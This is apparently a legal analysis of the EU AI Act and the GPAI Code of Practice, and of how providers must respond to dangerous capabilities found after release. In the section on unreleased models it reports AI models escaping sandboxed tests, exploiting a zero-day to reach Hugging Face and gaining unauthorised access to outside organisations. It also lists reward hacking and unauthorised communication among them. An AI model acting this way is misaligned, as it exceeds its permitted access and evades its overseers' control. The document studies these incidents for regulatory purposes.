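Article 55(2) of the Act grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with harmonised standards, so some descriptions of the Code overstate the benefits of signing. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company following the Code complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists more modest benefits: a smaller administrative burden, and more legal certainty and trust than proving compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI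 developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported an expectation that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet had counted about 26 at the start of August 2025. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same promises about dangerous capabilities as the full signatories. Many of the other full signatories are small companies, and the chapter affects them in practice only if they provide a systemic-risk model.

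Meta declined to sign in 2025 and is not on the list. Neither are the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

A provider that has not signed the Code has to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to the Commission's published answers, the provider must argue that its means are adequate. The Act doesn't list acceptable alternatives, so the Code is the obvious comparison. GovAI says the Code informs the Commission's assessment of what non-signatories do.

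The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so this is a practitioner's account of what the Office wants, not a legal ruling.

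A non-signatory should therefore expect to show that it has some way of noticing new evidence after release, such as a capability finding, and reassessing the risk. Whether it must also match the signatories' promise to send the AI Office updates is less clear. The provider could argue that points (a) and (b) contain no reporting duty, so its alternative does not need one. The Commission could answer that a description of a process, written before release, does not show whether the provider followed it in September. Each argument is partly right, because the Commission can insist on evidence when it assesses the provider's means of compliance, but the Act does not require the provider to send new evidence each time something changes.

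### Documentation the provider must keep current

Under Article 53(1)(a), both signatories and non-signatories must keep the model's technical documentation current, including its testing process and "the results of its evaluation", and provide it on request. In the European Commission's current text of the article, the exemption for open-source models does not extend to systemic-risk models. Annex XI sets the documentation's minimum content, which for systemic-risk models includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, of the measures for adversarial testing.

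The researchers' success in the test range may not count as one of "the results of its evaluation" if that phrase covers only tests that the provider ran or commissioned. Even so, the provider would find it difficult to leave its March file unchanged, because point (b) of Article 55(1) requires it to assess the risk, and the results of any new tests it runs for that purpose belong in the file.

The Act sets no deadline for updating the file, and the AI Office sees the file only on request. Signatories of the Code have also agreed, under Measure 10.1, to keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model's release and to track the key decisions in their risk assessment. If an attack happened in 2028, the AI Office could ask a signatory to show what it decided when it learned of the researchers' results in 2026.

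Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider to give companies that build on the model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and to keep that information up to date. The Commission says that providers must make this information available proactively. If the September finding changes what customers need to know about the model, the provider may have to tell them about the new ability even though the AI Office still has to ask. The provider can protect its trade secrets, and it could presumably describe the ability in general terms without explaining how to bring it out.

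## Which models the duty covers

Article 55 clearly applied to the model in the September example from the first day, because the model went on sale in the EU in March 2026 as a systemic-risk model. Whether the duty applied would be less clear if the model had gone on sale a year earlier, taken less computing power to train, changed since the researchers tested it, or never been released outside the company.

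### Models on sale before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers of general-purpose models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus moved several neighbouring deadlines but did not change this one, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

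The extra time depends on when the provider first offered the model in the EU, so a model that finished training in June 2025 but went on sale there that September gets none. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider in that position that expected difficulties should have told the AI Office how and when it would comply.

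If the September model had gone on sale in July 2025, its provider could probably ignore the researchers' results without breaching Article 55. A duty to be ready by a certain date is not normally a duty to be ready early, and the European Commission tells companies that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to such models. The opposing argument is that "take the necessary steps" describes a process that has to start before the deadline, and that a provider who ignores strong evidence of danger for eleven months is not taking those steps.

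If the model is still on sale in August 2027, the provider must assess its risks using everything it knows by then, including what researchers found in 2026. The Commission's guidelines excuse providers of these older models from retraining them, or making them unlearn something, in some circumstances, such as when information about the training data is missing. The provider must then explain the omission in its copyright policy and its summary of training content, so the Commission seems to have had copyright and data in mind. A provider might cite this passage to avoid training a hacking ability out of an old model, but it could hardly cite it to avoid filtering requests or restricting access, since neither involves retraining.

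### Models below the compute threshold

Suppose the September model took only 4 x 10^24 operations to train, less than half the threshold. The law then does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities on a par with those of the most advanced models. It may still have them, and Article 51(1)(a) makes the capabilities themselves the test, to be evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks.

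Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a more powerful one, can make the small model surprisingly strong. The European Commission's method for counting training compute excludes the operations used to train the more powerful model. It includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public. A distilled model can therefore stay well below 10^25 operations while having many of the more powerful model's capabilities.

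Providers also do not have to count compute used only for testing, so elicitation that leaves the model unchanged cannot push it over the compute threshold. Further training after release can, and the Commission expects providers to keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists.

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. On a literal reading, a capability finding can start this two-week period. If researchers' results show that the model matches the leading ones, the provider now knows that the condition is met, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

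The Commission reads the duty more narrowly. Under its guidelines, the time limit starts when a model meets a requirement that leads to the *presumption* of high-impact capabilities. The Commission could add benchmarks to these requirements by a delegated act, a type of legislation that lets it fill in the details of a law. Until it does, the only such requirements are the 10^25 compute threshold and a separate one for companies that modify somebody else's systemic-risk model. On this reading, the researchers' results do not start the time limit.

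The literal reading fits the text better, because Article 52(1) refers to the capability condition and does not mention the presumption. The Commission's reading is more workable, because a two-week deadline has to run from an event that a provider can date. Training compute crosses the threshold on a particular day, but there is no such date for matching the leading models, and the Commission itself expects that level to move as capabilities increase. Since the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, a provider that followed them would have a strong defence against a fine for late notification. A court could still prefer the literal reading, so a provider whose model matched the leaders on most benchmarks would be taking a risk by not notifying the Commission.

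According to the same guidelines, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class, and Article 55 applies to its provider, from the moment the model meets the capability condition. On the narrow reading, the provider of a small but very capable model could therefore have all the duties of Article 55 without having to tell anyone that the model exists, which is odd. If the model had the ability from the start, those duties arguably began at release, when the provider did not know about the ability. Fining the provider for the months before September would be hard to justify, but after September it can no longer claim that it didn't know.

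However, one dangerous ability may not be enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. Article 3(64) uses the plural "capabilities", and when the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced, it looks at training compute, benchmark scores and anything else that affects what the model can do. A model that matches the most advanced ones at breaking into networks but is mediocre at everything else might well stay outside the class.

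A finding fairly clearly creates a duty to notify when the provider of a model above the compute threshold has already notified the Commission and persuaded it that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, its decision to accept that argument will oblige the provider to notify again if the facts change substantially, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete or incorrect information. Test scores that were far too low because the provider used a small token budget would seem to count as such information, even if the provider reported them honestly. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

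A provider cannot obtain the exemption by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with dangerous capabilities still poses systemic risk even if the provider has trained it to refuse harmful requests. It treats the safeguards as part of how the provider meets its duties under Article 55.

**Designation.** The Commission does not have to wait for a notification. Under Article 52(4) it can itself put a model in the systemic-risk class if the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. It may do so unprompted or in response to a qualified alert. Annex XIII sets out the criteria:

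- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- the results of benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the number of registered end users.

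A capability finding is the kind of evidence needed for the third item. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and the researchers' agent software gave the September model both. The provider's duties under Article 55 would begin when the Commission informed it of the designation. The provider could ask the Commission to reconsider no sooner than six months after the designation, and would have to give new reasons.

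If a provider fails to notify the Commission as required, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1). The duties then apply from the day the model met the capability condition, and the provider may face a fine.

For a model below the threshold, the finding therefore matters mainly as evidence for designation. Getting that evidence to the Commission is difficult because, on the Commission's reading, the provider has no duty to report it. The Commission has to rely on researchers, the press and the scientific panel instead.

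### Later versions of a released model

Providers usually change a model after release. Suppose the researchers tested the version that went on sale in March, and in August the provider replaced it with a further-trained version. The provider might say that the researchers used a model it no longer sells to break into the test range.

The Commission's guidelines mostly rule this out. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on a huge body of data that gives a model its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not produce a new model. The March and August versions are therefore one model, and a finding about either is a finding about that model. The provider has to check whether the update still has the ability, and if it never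 withdrew the March version, it has to deal with that version too.

The European Commission says that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", which is firmer than anything in Article 55. This commits the Commission, but not the courts, to the view that the duty continues after release.

A model from a fresh pre-training run is a new model, even if the provider sells it as a minor upgrade. The researchers' results on the earlier model are then evidence about a similar model, not about the upgrade itself. Distilled models are harder to classify. The Commission lists distillation, merging models and quantisation (storing a model's parameters less precisely so that it costs less to run) among the reasons it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. A small model that had its own pre-training before learning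 from the large one looks new, while one that the provider made by cutting down the large model looks like the same model.

The lifecycle idea also helps providers, because the Commission says that the 2027 deadline covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A provider could therefore have released a model in July 2025, spent most of 2026 training it further, and sold the much stronger result without having to meet Article 55 until August 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a transitional rule, which is to spare companies from redoing old work at short notice. Recital 97 also provides an argument against this reading, since it says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission applies that sentence only to modifications by other companies, but the recital contains no such limit. If the 2026 version were a new model,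 it would have reached the market after the cut-off, and its provider would have to act on a finding immediately.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Models that nobody has released

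In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in environments designed to keep them off the internet. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), the models exploited vulnerabilities to get out and entered Hugging Face through a zero-day flaw, one the software's makers did not yet know about. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes its statement that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

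Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (roughly, "When unreleased AI models come to the law's attention", 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the tests. Outside experts who looked into the incident said that staff had noticed the models communicating in unexpected ways as early as May and had let the training continue.

Anthropic had a similar problem when one of its recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Anthropic's assessment in September found that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

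The Act has two exclusions for work done before a model's release. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they reach the market or go into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under Recital 97, providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. However, Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

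#### What the lawyers say

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had sent them formal requests for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises what each side told Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. In his view, the legislators never imagined this problem.

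An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison does not fit the legal definitions well. A model reaches the market when somebody supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face, and the Act contains no general rule that a model is on the market once it causes effects there. Article 2(8) does keep testing in real-world conditions within the Act. But the Act defines that as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather reliable data, and an unplanned break-in does not obviously qualify.

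The Commission has better arguments, and *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out the main one before the break-ins. Article 2(1)(a) applies to AI *systems* when a provider puts them into service, which includes supplying them for its own use in the EU. It applies to general-purpose *models* only when a provider places them on the market, which seems to leave out models that stay in-house. But companies usually connect a model to tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system. Recital 97 says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. On this argument, the Act still applies when a company uses its model in an internal system instead of selling it.

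Pistillo would leave two kinds of model outside the duty: those a company is still developing and testing and has not yet put to use, and those it builds and uses solely for scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. He separates science from product development with a test from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it is small in scale and takes place under controlled conditions. Training a deliberately flawed model to study the flaw would count as scientific research, but using a model to improve the training of the company's next product would not.

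The argument is weakest on geography, because the system has to go into service "in the Union" and Pistillo concedes that nobody knows how courts will interpret this. The case is plausible for an American company whose European staff use the internal model, but much weaker if the company keeps the model in San Francisco. The argument also relies heavily on a recital, which is not binding.

The Commission's guidelines list some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market, namely uses in processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might qualify. A model that is only being evaluated in a test environment does not, so these examples may not cover the Hugging Face case, depending on what else OpenAI was using the research model for.

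The lifecycle idea could matter more. If OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market, the two are one model on the Commission's account. Testing a new version would then be part of that model's lifecycle, and Article 2(8), which covers only activity before a model reaches the market, would no longer apply. This reasoning would not hold if the research model had its own pre-training run.

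The word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) concerns which risks a provider must assess, not which models the Act covers, and Pistillo warns against confusing the two questions. It does suggest that the provider of a model intended for the market must start assessing risk before release, and signatories of the Code have promised to proceed with development only if they find the risks acceptable. The notification rule also supports this reading, because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Scannell's statement is therefore too sweeping for a model that its developer intends to sell, although it may be right about one that was never intended for use outside the company.

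Whether a company must act on a capability finding depends on what it is doing with the model. Article 55 probably does not require it to act if the model is being tested for research, has stayed contained and has no closely related model on the market. The company probably must act if employees in the EU already use the model in their ordinary work. An escape does not clearly change the legal position, despite what the Commission's official said. The AI Office counts serious cyberattacks among the incidents that providers must report, which helps to explain why Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable. However, the reporting duty also applies only to providers of models within the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources say that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, which might force the Commission to choose among these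 arguments.

#### Consequences for a similar model already on sale

Suppose a research model, not the one on sale, attacked the test range on 7 September. Even if Scannell is entirely right about the research model, the provider still has duties for the model on sale. Article 2(8) exempts an activity, but it does not let the provider ignore what it learned from that activity when it assesses the "possible" risks of a product under Article 55(1)(b).

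How much the provider has to do depends on how close the research model is to its product. If the two share a pre-training run, the provider should treat the result as a finding about its own product. If they do not, but are alike in design and strength, they fit the Code's notion of a "similar model", and the provider has at least some evidence that its product can do the same. If the research model is much stronger, its success proves little about the product. The provider should then run the same test on the product, with the same agent software and token budget, and record the result. A failure is reassuring only if the product's performance has levelled off as the token budget increases.

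Huxiu reports that OpenAI identified four kinds of misbehaviour in its models: reward hacking (earning a good score by unintended means), excessive persistence, unauthorised communication, and taking on goals that other agents passed to them. A weaker model that went through similar training might have the same tendencies but be less able to escape. Its provider would have reason to test for those tendencies even if it were confident that the model could not break into anything.

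The provider can fairly point out that its product has safeguards the research model lacked. Those safeguards affect how large the risk is, and perhaps whether further measures are necessary, but the provider can only find out by doing the assessment.

A provider cannot use an unreleased research model to argue that its product has fallen behind the frontier. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match those of the most advanced *general-purpose AI models*, and Article 3(63) excludes pure research models from that category. On that wording, a company with a far more powerful model in its laboratory must still compare its product with the models that it and its competitors have put on the market.

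## Monitoring, reassessing and limiting risk after release

The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out how signatories should keep assessing a model's risks. Most of the required work happens inside the company, where staff look for new evidence about models already on the market and decide what it means.

### How findings reach the provider

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's chapter requires a signatory to complete a full assessment before releasing a model, from identifying its systemic risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. The signatory must repeat the assessment whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. It can still rely on the parts of an earlier assessment that remain sound, so a new finding about hacking need not mean redoing the work on biological weapons.

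Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter evaluations, which can be automatic and do not have to meet the Code's standards of rigour. It sets the trigger points for them and justifies these in its Framework. It can base them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or what the model's surroundings allow it to do. Depending on the results, it tests more broadly or deeply, or returns to a full assessment.

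Whether a provider discovers dangerous capabilities after release depends a good deal on what triggers new tests. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for companies to adapt from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposes new tests during development at each doubling of effective compute, after each round of post-training, before the model gets new tools and when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks. Nearly all of these triggers depend on something the provider does. Better agent software written by outsiders would set off none of them unless it raised a benchmark score. A signatory could partly close this gap by using inference compute as a trigger, for example by repeating its hacking tests each time the price per token halves, since attackers could then buy twice as many tokens for the same money.

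Besides lighter evaluations, signatories gather evidence through post-market monitoring, which Measure 3.5 requires. This means collecting information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has once it is on the market. A signatory must also monitor the model in any of its own products that use it. The measure lists eleven example methods, including bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of software repositories and known malware. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use any particular method on it.

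At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to complement pre-release tests with data on how people use a model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). However, usage data will not show an ability that no customer has yet brought out.

Under the Code's glossary, monitoring runs until the signatory stops making the model available. If people can download the model, the signatory could stop monitoring after removing the files from its site, even though thousands of copies might still be in use.

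Other measures require signatories to look beyond their own model. Under Measure 3.1 they gather general information about each risk, with methods such as web searches, literature reviews, expert interviews and studies of what competing models can do. Under Measure 2.1 they take into account information about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel or other bodies the Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A signatory would therefore find it hard to claim that it did not know of a published result. But both measures are steps in the full assessment, and a provider with no reason to repeat that assessment could overlook a paper for months without breaching either. The Commission would have a better case under Measure 3.5, because monitoring under that measure is continuous and the examples it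 lists include public forums.

### Access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. They get the most capable version on the market and, if available, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also get the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model that the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The signatory publishes its criteria for choosing among applicants, and it can give fewer people access to the more sensitive versions.

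What a finding proves depends on which version of the model the evaluators tested. If a helpful-only version broke into a test range, the model has the ability, but safeguards may still stop customers from using it. If the version on sale broke in, the safeguards failed too, and the provider has a more urgent problem.

Access must also be "adequate", which for hacking tests may depend on the budget for tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 17.75 billion tokens per model, and even that was not enough to reach the limits of the models' capabilities. A small research group with a few million free tokens would probably underestimate a model's capabilities, as the provider did.

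Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against the evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public, or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the signatory cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

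In the September example, the 30 business days would end on 19 October. The provider might argue for more time, because the exception could cover a paper describing an agent setup that turns a model on sale into a capable attacker. The provider has a commercial interest in the delay, but early publication could help attackers before the provider has tightened its filters.

The protection may not cover the researchers at all. The promise refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the signatory has admitted under Measure 3.5. If researchers simply opened a paid account, the provider could close it for breaching the terms of use. The measure's purpose supports a broader reading, because monitoring works better when outsiders are not afraid to report what they find, but the wording makes that reading difficult to argue.

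Measure 3.5 does not require evaluators to report their findings to the AI Office. It also does not expressly protect a confidential tip to the Office before the 30 days are up, though it would be odd to treat such a tip as publication. If neither the researchers nor the provider contacted the Office, its staff might first learn of the September finding from the paper.

### Deciding whether the risk is still acceptable

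Under Measure 4.1, a signatory judges each risk against criteria that it has described and justified in its Framework. For the four specified risks, which include cyber offence, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers. The signatory must define the tiers by the model's capabilities and can add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The Framework also describes, in general terms, which safeguards the signatory would need at each tier.

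METR's sample framework gives an example of a tier. A model reaches the cyber-offence tier when, after proper elicitation, it can solve with 50% reliability hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company would need strong protection against theft before developing such a model, and identity checks on customers who use its advanced hacking abilities before offering it to outsiders. METR warns that its suggested safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers, and the Code does not prescribe them.

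Suppose the provider in the September example had adopted this tier and its model performed like the most advanced models AISI tested. Those models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with AISI's smaller token budget and 14 hours with the larger one. Both horizons would be longer on METR's measure, because AISI required a higher reliability, 80%. With the larger budget, the provider's model would be clearly above the eight-hour tier. With the smaller one, it could be on either side, and a provider that tested only at that budget might conclude in good faith that its model was below the tier.

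The safety margin in Measure 4.1 should cover this kind of error. It must also take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A provider that knew of AISI's results could have multiplied its March estimate by about seven to allow for the larger budget, and would then have treated the model as above the tier from the start. After September, the provider has evidence that its own tests underestimated a model, so it should presumably use wider margins for its next one.

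Companies have some experience with such margins. Under its 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it treated the model as above it. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company did this with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said at the time that it had decided to strengthen the safeguards on its next model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, partly so that they would be ready before they were needed. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models' capabilities was low (Anthropic, 2026).

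Appendix 3 raises the standard for the new tests. The signatory must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers it is worried about, and match the tools and agent software that customers are likely to use. If the researchers' agent setup is public, the provider would find it hard to justify leaving it out. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, which here would run to 5 October. The provider must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless a proper search finds none or the model qualifies for an exemption.

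### Restricting a model that is already on sale

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, offering or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. It can restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

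The rule is harder to apply to a model already on sale than to one still in the laboratory, which the company can decide not to release. The better reading is probably that the provider can keep selling the model while it investigates, unless the evidence is already strong enough to make an unacceptable result foreseeable. The provider determined in March that the risks were acceptable, and the Code nowhere provides that a new finding automatically cancels such a determination. A strict reader could still argue that the provider "proceeds" every day it keeps selling the model, so it must stop on 7 September until it has finished its tests. The measure also sets no deadline for the investigation, which is a weakness when customers already have the model.

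Measure 5.1 lists safeguards a provider could add, for example filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse certain requests, or limiting access to vetted customers. The safeguards it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* suggests that Anthropic appears to be following this approach with Mythos, one of its most capable models, through staged access and vetted users.

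The provider's next steps for the September model would depend largely on the safeguards it already had. If it had already limited the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers, the new tests might not change its conclusion. If it had relied on the model being too weak to attack anything, the model would now have reached a tier without the safeguards that the Framework sets for that tier. The provider would then have to restrict hacking requests quickly, probably before 19 October, when the researchers can publish. It might also have to define a new tier above the model's current level, because Measure 4.1 always requires one that the model has not reached.

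All of this assumes that customers reach the model through the provider's own servers. The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which gets a product back from customers or disables it, although it defines both terms only for AI systems, not models. A provider that hosts its model can do both quickly. If people have downloaded the model, the provider can stop offering it but cannot get the copies back, and users can remove any safeguards that come with it. The provider of a downloadable model therefore has very few options when a dangerous capability is discovered after release, which is a good reason to require a wider safety margin beforehand.

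### Models assessed by comparison

Under Appendix 2, a signatory does not have to arrange outside evaluations for a particular systemic risk or give independent evaluators access after release if its model is a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that poses no more of that risk than a "safe reference model". For the model to qualify, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to materialise. The model must score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and the signatory must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

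A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Models that were on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 are exempt from both requirements. In either case, the signatory must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. For the older models, this last condition is the main protection against relying on a reference that nobody properly assessed.

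Suppose the provider in the September example released a smaller, cheaper model in June and treated it as similarly safe for cyber offence, with the March model as the reference. If the researchers' results give reasonable grounds to believe that the March model's risks are unacceptable, the March model can no longer serve as a reference. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or do everything it skipped for the June model. If the March model stopped qualifying on 7 September, the deadline would be 7 March 2027.

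The June model may well have the same ability, and if it does, six months is a long time. The simple benchmarks that made the two models look alike could have the same weakness as the March tests. Still, the grace period covers only the steps the provider was allowed to skip. The provider must keep monitoring the June model and running lighter evaluations, and must restrict the model if it finds the risks unacceptable. The researchers' results are also information about a similar model, so a sensible provider would test the June model with the same setup in September.

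If the provider concludes that the March model's risks are still acceptable, that model stays a safe reference and the June model keeps its exemption, so a single generous judgement would spare both models closer scrutiny.

### Who sets the tiers

A signatory defines its own risk tiers, tests its own model and interprets the results. It also earns money from the model, so it has an interest in finding the risk acceptable. Critics can reasonably ask whether this process limits a company at all.

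CSET accepts that providers choose how much risk they tolerate, but replies that they must define the risk tiers in advance, which prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This reply works well for a new model but less well for a capability found after release, because signatories must keep their Frameworks up to date, and a finding that a model's capabilities have materially changed is itself a reason to review the Framework. The company can thus reconsider its tiers just when one of them has become inconvenient. It would have to record the change and the reasons for it and give the AI Office the new version. The public would see much less, because, as CSET points out, signatories publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only in limited circumstances.

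Anthropic's voluntary safety policy shows how much a company can change the limits it sets for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

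This was a change to a voluntary policy, and it does not show that Anthropic has loosened its commitments under the Code. But it is relevant to the argument that withdrawing a model achieves little when a competitor's is just as dangerous. The Code's test is whether the risks from the signatory's own model are acceptable, and Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. The AI Office discussed such clauses, which it calls "marginal-risk" clauses, at the July 2026 meeting. CADE reports that the Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

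The Code has other checks on self-assessment. Signatories must divide responsibility for risk among different people. They can satisfy Measure 8.1 by, among other things, putting an executive who does not also run research or products in charge of monitoring how the company manages risk. In October 2026 the European Commission published a study with a detailed checklist for this measure, which the study described as the one most in need of clarification. Outside evaluators also take part in a full assessment, and because the tiers are measurable, others can later repeat the test. These checks make it difficult to hide a result. They are less useful when everyone agrees on the result but disagrees about what it means, for example whether success in a test range shows that a model could attack a real hospital.

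### What companies have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements, so the Code's tiers build on existing practice. The companies have written much less about what they will do when a model crosses a threshold after release.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that, under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company may update its safeguards and its safety case (its structured argument that a model is safe enough) after deployment if monitoring shows that this is necessary. The company also sets alert thresholds below its main capability levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the level itself, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding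 up its safeguards. Alert thresholds provide a safety margin, because the company starts to act before it is certain that a model has reached the capability level. But "may be updated if deemed necessary" leaves the company more discretion than the Code does, since a signatory must act once it finds a risk unacceptable.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

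Between Risk Reports, Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It does not commit to publishing one after a new finding about a model already on sale. If researchers reported a dangerous ability a week after a Risk Report came out, Anthropic's policy would allow it to wait nearly six months before publishing an analysis.

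The September finding might not come under that policy's thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. None is specifically about hacking. Anthropic's second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does cover cyber offence and evaluates capabilities in tiers. The company wrote it for California's law on frontier AI "and other regulatory requirements", so it is more likely to contain Anthropic's commitments under the Code. OpenAI also has two documents, a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares them with Anthropic's policy. Anyone who wants to know what a company must do about a late discovery therefore first needs to check which document the company gave the AI Office as its Framework.

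## Updating the Model Report and telling the AI Office

The Model Report is the main document from which the AI Office learns what a provider believes its model can do. A signatory must give the Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, and must keep the report up to date afterwards. The Code can therefore require a provider to tell the Office about a dangerous capability that has not hurt anyone.

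### What the report must contain

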